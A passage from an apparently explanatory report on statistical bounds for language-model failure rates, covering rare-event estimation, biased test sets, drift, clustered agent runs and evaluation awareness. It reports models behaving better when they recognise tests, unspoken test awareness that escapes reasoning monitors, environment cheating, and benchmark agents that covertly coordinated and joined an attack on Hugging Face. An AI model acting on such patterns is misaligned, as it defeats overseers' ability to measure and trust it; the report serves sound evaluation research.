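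Two of their methods use importance sampling on the inputs, with gradients showing which changes would make the target token more likely. These methods can succeed only if they find an input that produces the target. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), doesn't need to find one:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the final activations, from which the model computes a score for every possible next token.
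2. Split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives $n^2$ artificial sets of activations.
4. Report the fraction of these for which the target token would have the highest score.

65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations of the two parts, so the method can produce estimates below 1 in a billion. It assumes that the parts are independent, although the split only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose the target wins only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme for 1 input in 20,000. If the parts are independent, both are extreme for 1 input in 400 million. But if the second is extreme in 1% of the cases where the first is, the true probability is 1 in 2 million, which is 200 times as high. The sample has only about a 3% chance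 of including such an input, so the developer would probably see no sign of the error.

Both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other target tokens, which a developer wouldn't know. This adjustment replaced estimates of zero with small positive numbers.

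*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without this adjustment. Importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate their probabilities. The paper also introduced a method that divides a rare event into more common stages. It starts with many artificial activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes altered copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth are kept at each of nine stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or 1 in a billion.

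This method assumes that the starting activations come from the right distribution. Parulekar and Liu fit a heavy-tailed distribution, but they treat its coordinates as independent after a transformation that removes correlations. They traced some severe underestimates, especially for hexadecimal inputs, to errors in the tails of this distribution.

The best method depends on how serious overestimates and underestimates are. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both about equally, their new method beat QLD on two of the three models and tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD won because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release would usually prefer errors in that direction, but QLD can still underestimate.

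*Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists new methods for Wu and Hilton's tests as an open problem. It argues that such rare events matter because a model that intends to subvert supervision might misbehave only in the few cases where supervision is going to fail. So far, the tests involve single tokens and random strings, which are very different from an agent's decision to delete a database.

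### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

The chance of failure can differ enormously between similar contexts. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of responding harmfully to a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance for one rewording of it. A few high-risk queries can account for most of the risk in a deployment, and a small evaluation may miss them all.

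Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the most dangerous queries in an evaluation to forecast how dangerous the worst ones in a larger deployment will be. They first measure each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this to a score and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

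$$\psi = -\log(-\log p), \qquad \log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds, and $a$ and $b$ are the fitted constants. Extending the line gives the scores of rarer queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The magnitude of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and under a straight-line extrapolation it falls by another third of its current value with each tenfold increase in $n$. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore at least about 0.2% for one query in 10,000, 1.7% for one in 100,000 and 6.5% for one in a million.

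The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and that the ten highest are far enough into the tail for it to apply. They also assume that the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, although they note that attackers may adapt to the model.

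In a test of the forecasts, a model generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

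The method's estimates were too low 34% of the time, so they can't serve as 95% upper bounds. Most of the tests also missed other harmful answers because they measured only the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller test with sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% three-quarters of the time.

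The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The chance that at least one query causes a failure can be high even if each query is individually unlikely to cause one. Most of the $p_i$ came from the measured values, and the most extreme ones came from the fitted line. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

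Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful response, not just one fixed sentence. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 reworded queries to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set, and found that the evaluation set was a good predictor of the worst risks in the deployment set. This test was easier than a real deployment because the deployment set was only about twice as large as the evaluation set, and because each original query had 25 rewordings, so nearly every original would have had versions in both sets.

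A forecast based on the ten most dangerous queries can't account for a kind of query that the evaluation missed. Suppose 1 in 10,000 deployment queries uses an attack that always works. A set of 1,000 evaluation queries has a 90% chance of including no such attack, and the fitted line's estimate of the elicitation probability for one query in 10,000 could then be 0.2% when the true value is 100%. The developer would need about 30,000 evaluation queries to have a 95% chance of including the attack at least once, which matches the 3/n rule.

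## Selected, drifting and dependent test cases

The 3/n rule assumes that every test case is an independent draw from the deployment mix. Few evaluations meet that condition. People choose the test items, developers choose the model after seeing its results, traffic changes while the logs accumulate, and one fault can affect thousands of cases.

### Test items chosen for a purpose

Models fail on OpenAI's challenging prompts, which come from earlier models' failures, far more often than on ordinary requests. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content for 16.9% of the violence prompts, but in only 13.7 of every 100,000 production responses. The test result would have been a safe upper bound on the production rate, but more than a thousand times too high as an estimate of it.

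If the overestimate were always the same, the developer could divide by it. The results that Williams and colleagues give for hateful content show that it isn't:

| Model | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 production responses | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 1,026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 418 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 118 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |

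Williams and colleagues tried a more flexible correction. For each category, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two rates for the three older models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's production rate. For hateful content, the line gave 18.6 per 100,000, about half the true rate. For non-violent wrongdoing, such as helping with fraud, GPT-5.4 failed on none of the challenging prompts, and the line gave 0.7 per 100,000 when the true rate was 11.4.

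A test made of difficult items can also give too low a failure rate, especially when the items come from a predecessor's failures. If the predecessor always fails on one 1% of contexts and the candidate always fails on a different 1%, their failure rates are equal. But on a test set built from the predecessor's failures, the predecessor fails every item and the candidate fails none. Rerunning both models on the same items wouldn't change this, because the set contains none of the contexts on which the candidate fails.

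Selection is harmless if the developer knows each case's probability of being selected. A developer who keeps every flagged conversation and a random 1% of the others can give each of the others a weight of 100. But nobody knows the probability that a red-teamer (someone who attacks a model to find its faults) would think of a particular prompt. A failure on such a prompt proves that the failure is possible, and a fixed set of prompts can show whether a known fault has come back. To estimate a failure rate, the developer also has to grade a random sample of logged contexts. Comparing the results on the two sets shows how unusual the chosen prompts are.

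### A benchmark that measures something else

Even a random sample of contexts doesn't help if the grader scores the wrong outcome. For example, a coding benchmark may record whether the candidate's program passes its tests, while the developer wants to know whether the candidate deleted any files along the way.

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) studied this problem in an artificial setting without a language model. Each system under evaluation is a point in an eight-dimensional space, and each measurement gives its position along one direction, with some noise. The benchmark's four measurements together cover only three dimensions. The deployment outcome is the point's position along another direction, which lies partly outside those three dimensions.

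Over 50 repetitions with different geometries and data, 95% split conformal prediction intervals calibrated on benchmark outcomes covered, on average, 94.98% of benchmark outcomes but only 10.07% of deployment outcomes. Intervals calibrated on deployment outcomes covered 94.42% of deployment outcomes.

Conformal prediction's guarantee held here, because it covers only the outcome used for calibration. The gap also doesn't come from an unrepresentative choice of test items. It widens, and coverage falls, as more of the deployment direction lies outside the benchmark's dimensions, so the 10.07% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real benchmark.

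To repair the intervals without deployment outcomes, Mansouri and Arai widen them to allow for the part of the deployment direction that the benchmark misses:

$$|Y - \hat y| \le \delta + R\,g$$

Here $Y$ is the deployment outcome, $\hat y$ is its prediction from the benchmark, and $\delta$ is a limit on the benchmark's error. $g$ is the length of the missing part, and $R$ limits how far a system can differ in ways the benchmark can't detect. These intervals covered 94.91% of deployment outcomes. However, benchmark results alone can't determine $R$, just as simulated runs can't determine how far the simulator is from reality. The intervals may also be too wide to use. With no benchmark error, they settled a yes-or-no decision for 69.9% of systems when $g$ was 0.5 and 45.4% when $g$ was 1.

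Mansouri and Arai also tested their approach on real data about materials. The benchmark outcome was a material's formation energy, as predicted by 15 published models, and the decision depended on the band gap, an electrical property. Deciding by majority among materials with similar predictions gave the wrong answer for 20.3% of new materials. Under a stricter rule, they decided from the similar materials only when all of them agreed, and otherwise looked up the band gap. This reduced the errors to 0.128%, but nearly all of the improvement came from looking up the band gap, which they did in all but 2.46% of cases.

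### Choosing the best checkpoint

During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and may release the one that does best on the test. If the developer then computes a bound from the same test results, the bound will tend to be too low.

A model that gives 299 sound responses out of 299 gets a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of just below 1%. A checkpoint with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of such a result. With 20 such checkpoints and independent results, there is a 64% chance that at least one has no failures. If the checkpoint with the fewest failures is chosen, its bound is therefore wrong 64% of the time instead of 5%. Its measured failure rate is about 0.13% on average, an eighth of the true rate. In practice, checkpoints from one training run tend to fail on the same cases, which reduces the bias by an amount that is hard to know.

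The simplest fix is to use held-out data. The developer uses 299 cases to choose a checkpoint and another 299 to compute its bound. Because the second set was not used in the choice, the chance of a wrong bound returns to 5%. The second set also reveals the selection bias, since a checkpoint with a true failure rate of 1% will fail on about three of those cases on average.

The alternative is to split the error allowance, as Learn then Test does for settings. With 20 checkpoints, each gets a bound at 99.75% confidence, and the developer can release any of them. A bound below 1% now takes 597 cases without a failure, almost the same as the total for the held-out method. This requires more grading, because all 20 checkpoints have to answer all 597 cases, giving 11,940 responses instead of 6,279. But the number of cases grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, reaching only 986 for 1,000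 checkpoints.

Error splitting works however similar the checkpoints are, but the developer has to settle the list of checkpoints before grading. If the developer studies the failures, trains the model to avoid them and repeats the test on the same cases, the new checkpoint depends on the earlier results and the bound no longer holds. A held-out set becomes unreliable in the same way if the developer keeps reusing it.

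### Training on the test cases

The logs that supply contexts for replay are also useful training data. If the developer trains the candidate on some of them, the candidate will probably do better on those contexts than on new ones.

A candidate model might fail on 2% of new contexts but only 0.2% of those it saw in training. If half of the 10,000 replayed contexts were in the training data, the expected result is about 110 failures, or 1.1%, with a 95% upper bound of about 1.3%. Replaying more contexts from the same logs would bring the bound closer to 1.1%, and so further below the 2% failure rate on new contexts.

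This is a particular risk for replay because the same permission often covers both replay and training, as it did for the ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI replayed. Williams and colleagues don't report whether OpenAI also trained the next model on any of those conversations.

A developer can prevent the problem by reserving a random share of the logs before training starts. It should reserve all of a user's conversations together, because people often return with the same project or question. The developer can then measure how much the candidate benefited from seeing the training logs by comparing its failure rate on them with its rate on the reserved logs. Comparing old logs with logs collected after training is less reliable, because the traffic may have changed.

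If the developer also used the grader to reward the candidate in training, the candidate may have learned to write failures that the grader misses. It would then write them in reserved contexts too, so the developer needs people or a different grader to check some of the responses.

### Drift within a deployment

Failure rates can also change while the same model stays in use. Williams and colleagues compared the variation in weekly misbehaviour rates within each deployment with the variation between adjacent deployments. They left out weeks with less than half the usual amount of data, as well as GPT-5.4, which had only two weeks of data. The median variation was larger within a deployment than between adjacent deployments.

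At face value, this means that for a typical kind of misbehaviour, the week of collection matters more than which of two successive models produced the data. But OpenAI's changes to the system prompt and other adjustments confound the comparison, and random noise could also contribute. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week if evenly spread. Unsafe responses about self-harm occurred at a rate of 5.6 per 100,000, so an average week would contain fewer than one. A weekly rate based on so few cases can double or drop to zero by chance.

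The comparison also reverses above the 75th percentile, where the differences between deployments are larger. Fresh logs from the predecessor would therefore reduce the ordinary error from drift, but they can't show the large changes introduced by a new model.

A bound from pooled logs can be too low if failures are becoming more common, or too high if they are becoming less common. Suppose the failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, from 1.1% in week 1 to 2.0% in week 10, and the developer grades 1,000 responses each week. Pooling all ten weeks gives an upper bound of 1.8%, which is below the week 11 rate of 2.1%. Using only the last two weeks gives a less precise bound of 2.5%, which is above the week 11 rate. If the rate keeps rising, that bound will be too low by week 16.

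Plotting the failure rate by week often reveals such a trend, and the betting tests for a shift can detect it with a known rate of false alarms. To repair the bound, the developer can give recent cases more weight and add an allowance based on how much the rate has changed over similar periods. The developer also has to state which period the bound covers. Williams and colleagues checked their GPT-5.4 forecasts against traffic from 7 to 21 days after release, so their results don't show how accurate the forecasts would have been months later.

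### Users who adapt

A new model can change the traffic. People learn what an assistant can't do and stop asking for it, so the logs contain few of the tasks that the predecessor handled badly. When a better model arrives, people start asking for those tasks again.

This can raise the failure rate even if the candidate is better at everything. In the table below, the candidate fails less than half as often as the predecessor on long tasks and half as often on short ones:

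| | Fails on short tasks | Fails on long tasks | Overall, with 2% long tasks | Overall, with 20% long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 1% | 20% | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| Candidate | 0.5% | 8% | 0.65% | 2.0% |

Replay on the old mix of tasks predicts that the failure rate will fall from 1.4% to 0.65%. If users respond to the improvement by bringing ten times as many long tasks, the rate instead rises to 2.0%. Users can also adapt in ways that make failures rarer, for instance by learning to give clearer instructions.

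Williams and colleagues warn that recent traffic may not match a more capable model's traffic, but they didn't measure how users adapt. A small trial might also miss this adaptation, because habits take time to change and users who are randomly switched between models can't learn what the new one does well. Before release, the developer can bound the failure rate for each type of task and combine the bounds using the largest plausible share of long tasks. After release, it can track the share of each type.

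### Clustered cases

Test cases often come in clusters, such as several responses from one conversation, many tasks in one code repository, or 25 rewordings of the same question. If one case in a cluster fails, the others are also more likely to fail.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the losses of any two cases in a cluster, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single loss. In a cluster of $m$ cases, the total loss has $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$. If different clusters are independent, the average loss over $n$ cases has the variance

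$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (m-1)\rho\big)$$

The factor in brackets is called the design effect. Dividing the number of cases by it gives the effective sample size. With 1,000 conversations of 10 responses each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 10,000 responses have an effective sample size of about 3,600. At that correlation and a failure rate of 2%, if one response fails, any other response in the same conversation has a 21.6% chance of failing.

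The loss is severe for large clusters. If 1,200 agents run in one shared environment and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 1,199 × 0.3, or about 361, and the agents provide only as much information as about three independent cases. Launching more agents in that environment barely helps, because the effective number of independent cases can never exceed $1/\rho$, or about 3.3.

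Clustering makes the usual margin of error too small, though it doesn't bias the average. The developer can detect it by counting how many conversations the failures come from. If 200 of the 10,000 responses are failures and they occur independently, they should be spread over about 180 conversations, so finding them all in 60 would show that they are clustered. The developer can then estimate the margin of error from the variation between conversation averages, or grade one random response per conversation.

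When no agent fails, the data can't show whether failures cluster, and the design effect isn't enough to correct the bound, because different kinds of dependence with the same correlation can give very different bounds. If 1,200 independent agents all succeed, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate is 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect reduces the 1,200 cases to an effective 3.3, which raises the bound to about 59%. But the bound is higher still if the correlation arises because a shared condition has a 30% chance of giving every agent the same outcome, and the agents are otherwise independent. In that case, even with a failure rate of 83%, there is a 5% chance that all 1,200 succeed, so the 95% upper bound is 83%.

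All of this can be true even if the 1,200 agents are exchangeable with each other. If they are, conformal prediction could give a valid range for the next agent in the same environment, but deployment will consist of other environments. For a claim about those, each environment is one case, just as each release is one case in a claim about the next model.

### Agents that made contact

Developers often assume that runs are independent because they start them separately. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), led by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents later took part in an attack on Hugging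 Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The 1,200 agents had read each other's messages, and many were following a common plan. When METR picked 30 agents at random, 9 had at some point received assignments traceable to one coordinating agent. The incident is therefore a single case of a group of agents organising an attack, and a second run of the same benchmark might produce no attack or a larger one. Treating the agents as independent would give a 95% interval of 56% to 61% for the share that join an attack, based on the 700 that did, but that interval would be meaningless as a forecast.

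The agents' outcomes also had a shared cause that preceded any contact between them. Many of the agents that looked for a way around their task had an impossible one because of an unintended fault in the benchmark. Perfect isolation would have kept the agents from cooperating, but their outcomes would still have been correlated.

Contact between agents can also cause failures that can't occur in tests of single agents. According to METR, the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. If a failure requires a hundred agents, its rate in tests of one agent is zero, whatever the sample size. A developer that plans to deploy many agents together must therefore test them in groups, keep the groups in separate environments, and count each group as one case. It must also check the logs for contact between groups, since OpenAI's agents made contact even though they were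 supposed to be separate.

METR cautions that its data missed a small part of the activity, and that its analysis of the transcripts relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. The counts are therefore approximate, but no plausible correction to them would show that the agents being studied were independent.

### When clean tests stop adding confidence

A developer may suspect that its tests are dependent without knowing how strongly. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include that suspicion among the beliefs stated in conservative Bayesian inference.

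They describe a series of tests with two numbers, the failure rate $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that a failure is followed by another failure. If $\lambda = x$, the tests are independent. If $\lambda$ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. The probability that all $n$ tests succeed is

$$(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}$$

When $\lambda = 1$, every test repeats the outcome of the first and the formula reduces to $1-x$. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten or ten million. A system can similarly pass any number of tests if all the cases are too easy or the grader can't recognise the failure.

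Salako and Zhao considered three assessors with different priors, who each had a 5% suspicion that the tests were positively correlated. As clean tests accumulated, each assessor's confidence in the system rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. They prove that this happens for any suspicion of positive correlation above zero, provided the prior on the failure rate is continuous.

A follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), reaches a similar result but requires the assessor to state fewer beliefs. In its main example, an assessor is 75% confident before testing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. The table gives the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs, calculated from the paper's formulas, for an assessor who does not suspect any dependence between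 tests and for one who sees a 5% chance that they are positively correlated.

| Tests without a failure | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.07% |

The fall in the right-hand column follows from the stated beliefs, although it looks paradoxical. In the worst case, a good system fails once in 100,000 responses, so it would almost certainly fail at least once in a million independent tests. A million successes are then better explained by a worse system whose tests all give the same result. An assessor who sees such a record should inspect the tests.

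Confidence doesn't fall as passed tests accumulate if the system might have no faults, because a perfect system also passes every test. With 75% confidence in perfection and a 5% suspicion of correlation, confidence rises towards a limit of about 94%. Salako and Zhao have simple protection systems for nuclear reactors in mind. A language model could meet the condition of possible perfection for a failure that its permissions make impossible, but hardly for inventing facts.

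In one of the paper's examples, a system that can't be perfect passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on its probability of failure is 4.7 in 100,000. With even a 0.35% suspicion that they are not, the bound is 10%, about 2,000 times as high.

A few failures can help, because they rule out the possibility that every test must give the same result. A long run of successes afterwards can then bring confidence close to 100%. Each failure greatly increases the number of tests this takes, and failures in a row increase it further. But if the failures are isolated and the assessor's suspicion of positive correlation is at least as strong as its initial confidence in the system, the worst-case confidence remains zero however many successes follow.

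A developer can get some of this reassurance without waiting for the candidate to fail. It can insert known failures among the responses to check that the grader flags them, and run an older model with known faults through the same test cases to check that the cases can expose those faults. Neither check shows that the candidate's outcomes are independent. Salako and Zhao's statistical model can't represent 1,200 agents that all read the same messages, because it links each test only to the one before it, with the same strength throughout.

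## Models that can tell a test from deployment

A candidate can also pass a long series of tests because it recognises them as tests and behaves differently than it would in deployment. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test, can make a bound far too low even when the test cases are independent and the grader makes no mistakes.

Suppose a candidate fails on 1% of contexts when it doesn't suspect a test, and never fails when it does. If it recognises 99% of the cases in a test suite as tests, its measured failure rate is 0.01%. In deployment, only 5% of contexts look like tests to it, so its failure rate is 0.95%, 95 times as high. A suite of 10,000 cases would produce one failure on average, and one failure gives a 95% upper bound of 0.047%, a twentieth of its failure rate in deployment.

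Weighting could correct this in principle. Contexts that the candidate takes to be real make up 1% of the suite and 95% of deployment, so each should get a weight of 95. But the developer can't tell which contexts these are. Even if it could, the effective sample size would be only about 110, and there is a 37% chance that the 100 or so contexts would contain no failures. If the candidate recognises every test, overlap fails because the suite has no contexts that it takes to be real. A million more tests would then only make the estimated failure rate of zero more precise.

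When the logs lack agent tasks, the developer can write some, but these are also tests, and an invented user or imitation tool may reveal this to the candidate. Matching the topic, length and difficulty of real requests doesn't help if the candidate reacts to some other difference.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model that can recognise tests when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. Even if it does, it may not say so, and saying so doesn't mean it will behave differently. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures the ability to recognise tests partly by asking a model, after it finishes a task, whether the task was an evaluation. It separately counts how often models mention a test unprompted.

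In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Half came from each. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All the models guessed "test" too often.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models represent internally with what they write. They used a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations, to tell benchmark questions from real chats. Given a benchmark question and a real chat, the probe at each model's best layer ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time. A judge found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's written responses,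 and the probe's scores barely predicted which responses would show such signs (the correlation was always below 0.19). The probe may be reacting to the style of benchmark questions, so this is only weak evidence of awareness that the models don't express in writing. But the results suggest that a developer can't substitute one measure for the other.

*Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* describes models trained to believe that they should add type hints, an optional notation in Python code, when someone is evaluating them. Extra type hints can then reveal a suspicion that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a similar marker. The marker almost disappeared when the model was told that it was not in an evaluation, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because someone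 could still be evaluating a deployed model. These models were deliberately trained to behave this way, so they don't show how common unspoken awareness of being evaluated is in other models.

### GPT-5.2 in tests and in real use

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from an evaluation. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Another monitor searched for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade the model.

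| Measure | Traditional tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| The separate copy labels it an evaluation | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning shows metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The separate copy easily recognised the traditional tests, largely from obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The production conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

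In simulated deployments, which replay logged conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluation-like. However, in these simulations GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. Before a release, the candidate has to continue its predecessor's conversations, and it might detect that the earlier responses aren't its own.

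One of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 tests this more directly, because stated awareness was among the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked. They used GPT-5.2's conversations to predict that GPT-5.4 would mention being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 2.2, down from 10.3 for GPT-5.2. The forecast was good, although it rests on only about five cases if there were 200,000 replays. The rate may have fallen because GPT-5.4 suspects tests less often or because it mentions its suspicions less often.

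### Effects on behaviour

The simplest way to test whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is in a test is to tell it so. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this by adding one line to an environment that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The author calls the result very tentative, since the research took a couple of days and the comparison uses one line in one environment.

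In *Value Leakage* (2026), a note announcing an evaluation greatly reduced the influence of models' own values on their answers in almost all the models tested. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten mostly older models had to follow a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. Compliance differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model, between prompts that said the answers might be monitored and prompts that said they wouldn't be. About a quarter of the variation in these gaps was associated with the particular pairing of model and value, so a developer can't assume that a gap measured for one kind of failure applies to another.

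Some studies have found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and co-authors, who found a compliance gap above 1% in only 5 of 25 models. In *The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace*, an independent researcher reports that a 22-point effect, which they had first attributed to one model's statements that it was in a test, disappeared in a preregistered replication on new cases.

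If telling a model that it is in a test does not change its behaviour, the model may already have detected the test. Suppose it detects 80% of test cases unaided, and detection lowers its failure rate by 20 percentage points. The announcement can then affect only the other 20% of cases, so it lowers the measured failure rate by at most 4 points, which a small experiment could easily miss.

Researchers can avoid this problem by suppressing the model's internal representation of a test. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted in the discussion thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Suppressing one such representation moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. The altered model misbehaved more often than an unaltered Claude Opus 4.5, but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The talk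 *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result for Sonnet 4.5.

Awareness of being tested can make a model either more or less likely to refuse a request. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives examples of both. One model refused a harmful request while its reasoning showed awareness of a test, and complied after the researchers suppressed that awareness. In another example, increasing awareness turned a refusal into compliance.

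### Tests that make a model look worse

A model can recognise a test and still fail it because it wrongly guesses what the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' behaviour in a safety test and in comparable production situations. The test measures whether an agent respects warnings it encounters during a task.

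All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Models that correctly guessed the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. The success rate was only 22.8% when they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the task, presumably because they took the warning for an attack.

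These figures alone don't show that the guesses caused the failures, since some scenarios may be both harder and more misleading. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models about the test. Naming the right objective and naming a wrong one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. Telling the models only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but their reasoning had already mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts.

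An upper bound from this test would have been too high for production, which is safer than one that is too low. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better scores on the test tended to do better in production, so the test was still useful for comparing models.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more extreme case, in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that encouraged cheating. The model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. A developer who knows only that a candidate recognises its tests therefore can't tell whether the measured failure rate is too high or too low.

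### What matching awareness rates leave open

The obvious remedy is realistic replay, which removes the exam questions and artificial file names that let models recognise traditional tests. The measurements on GPT-5.2 support it. If the candidate in the first example took 5% of replays and 5% of real contexts for tests, and its failures were otherwise the same, replay would give the correct failure rate of 0.95%.

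But a model with similar awareness rates on replay and production may still be able to tell them apart. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated and 5.4% of real traffic as evaluations. Ignoring sampling error, this difference implies only that the total variation distance between the two kinds of traffic is at least 0.3%. As with the discriminator tests of simulated tools, a more capable candidate might notice differences that the separate copy missed.

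A small difference in how often an agent recognises a test can also hide a large difference in failure rates. Suppose 1 real context in 1,000 gives an agent the chance to bypass a permission check, and the agent always takes it. Its failure rate is 100 per 100,000. If the replay's imitation tools make the agent suspicious in exactly those contexts, and it behaves well when suspicious, its failure rate in replay is zero, even though the share of contexts it recognises as tests has risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

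Simulated tools could well let a model tell a test from deployment. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in the tools' responses can reveal a replay as artificial even when the task is real, and that models are getting better at noticing them. Flaws in a simulation can also make models less likely to suspect a test. A comment under *Predicting LLM safety before release*, a forum post about OpenAI's study, suggests that tool errors and other surprises make models suspect a test in real deployment too. The commenter believes this is why, when the tools weren't simulated, models suspected a test less often in replay than in production. These two effects could occur in different contexts and still cancel out in the overall rate.

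Measures based on reasoning also miss suspicions that a model never mentions. Its stated awareness is then zero in both replay and production, so the rates match even if the model can tell the two apart. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Mythos has already shown test-aware behaviour with no trace in its reasoning. Anthropic also acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

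Comparing a predecessor's failure rates in replay and production captures the effect of any cue, even one that nobody has identified. But if the candidate is better at spotting tests, the error measured for the predecessor will tend to be smaller than the candidate's.

### The assumption that the bound needs

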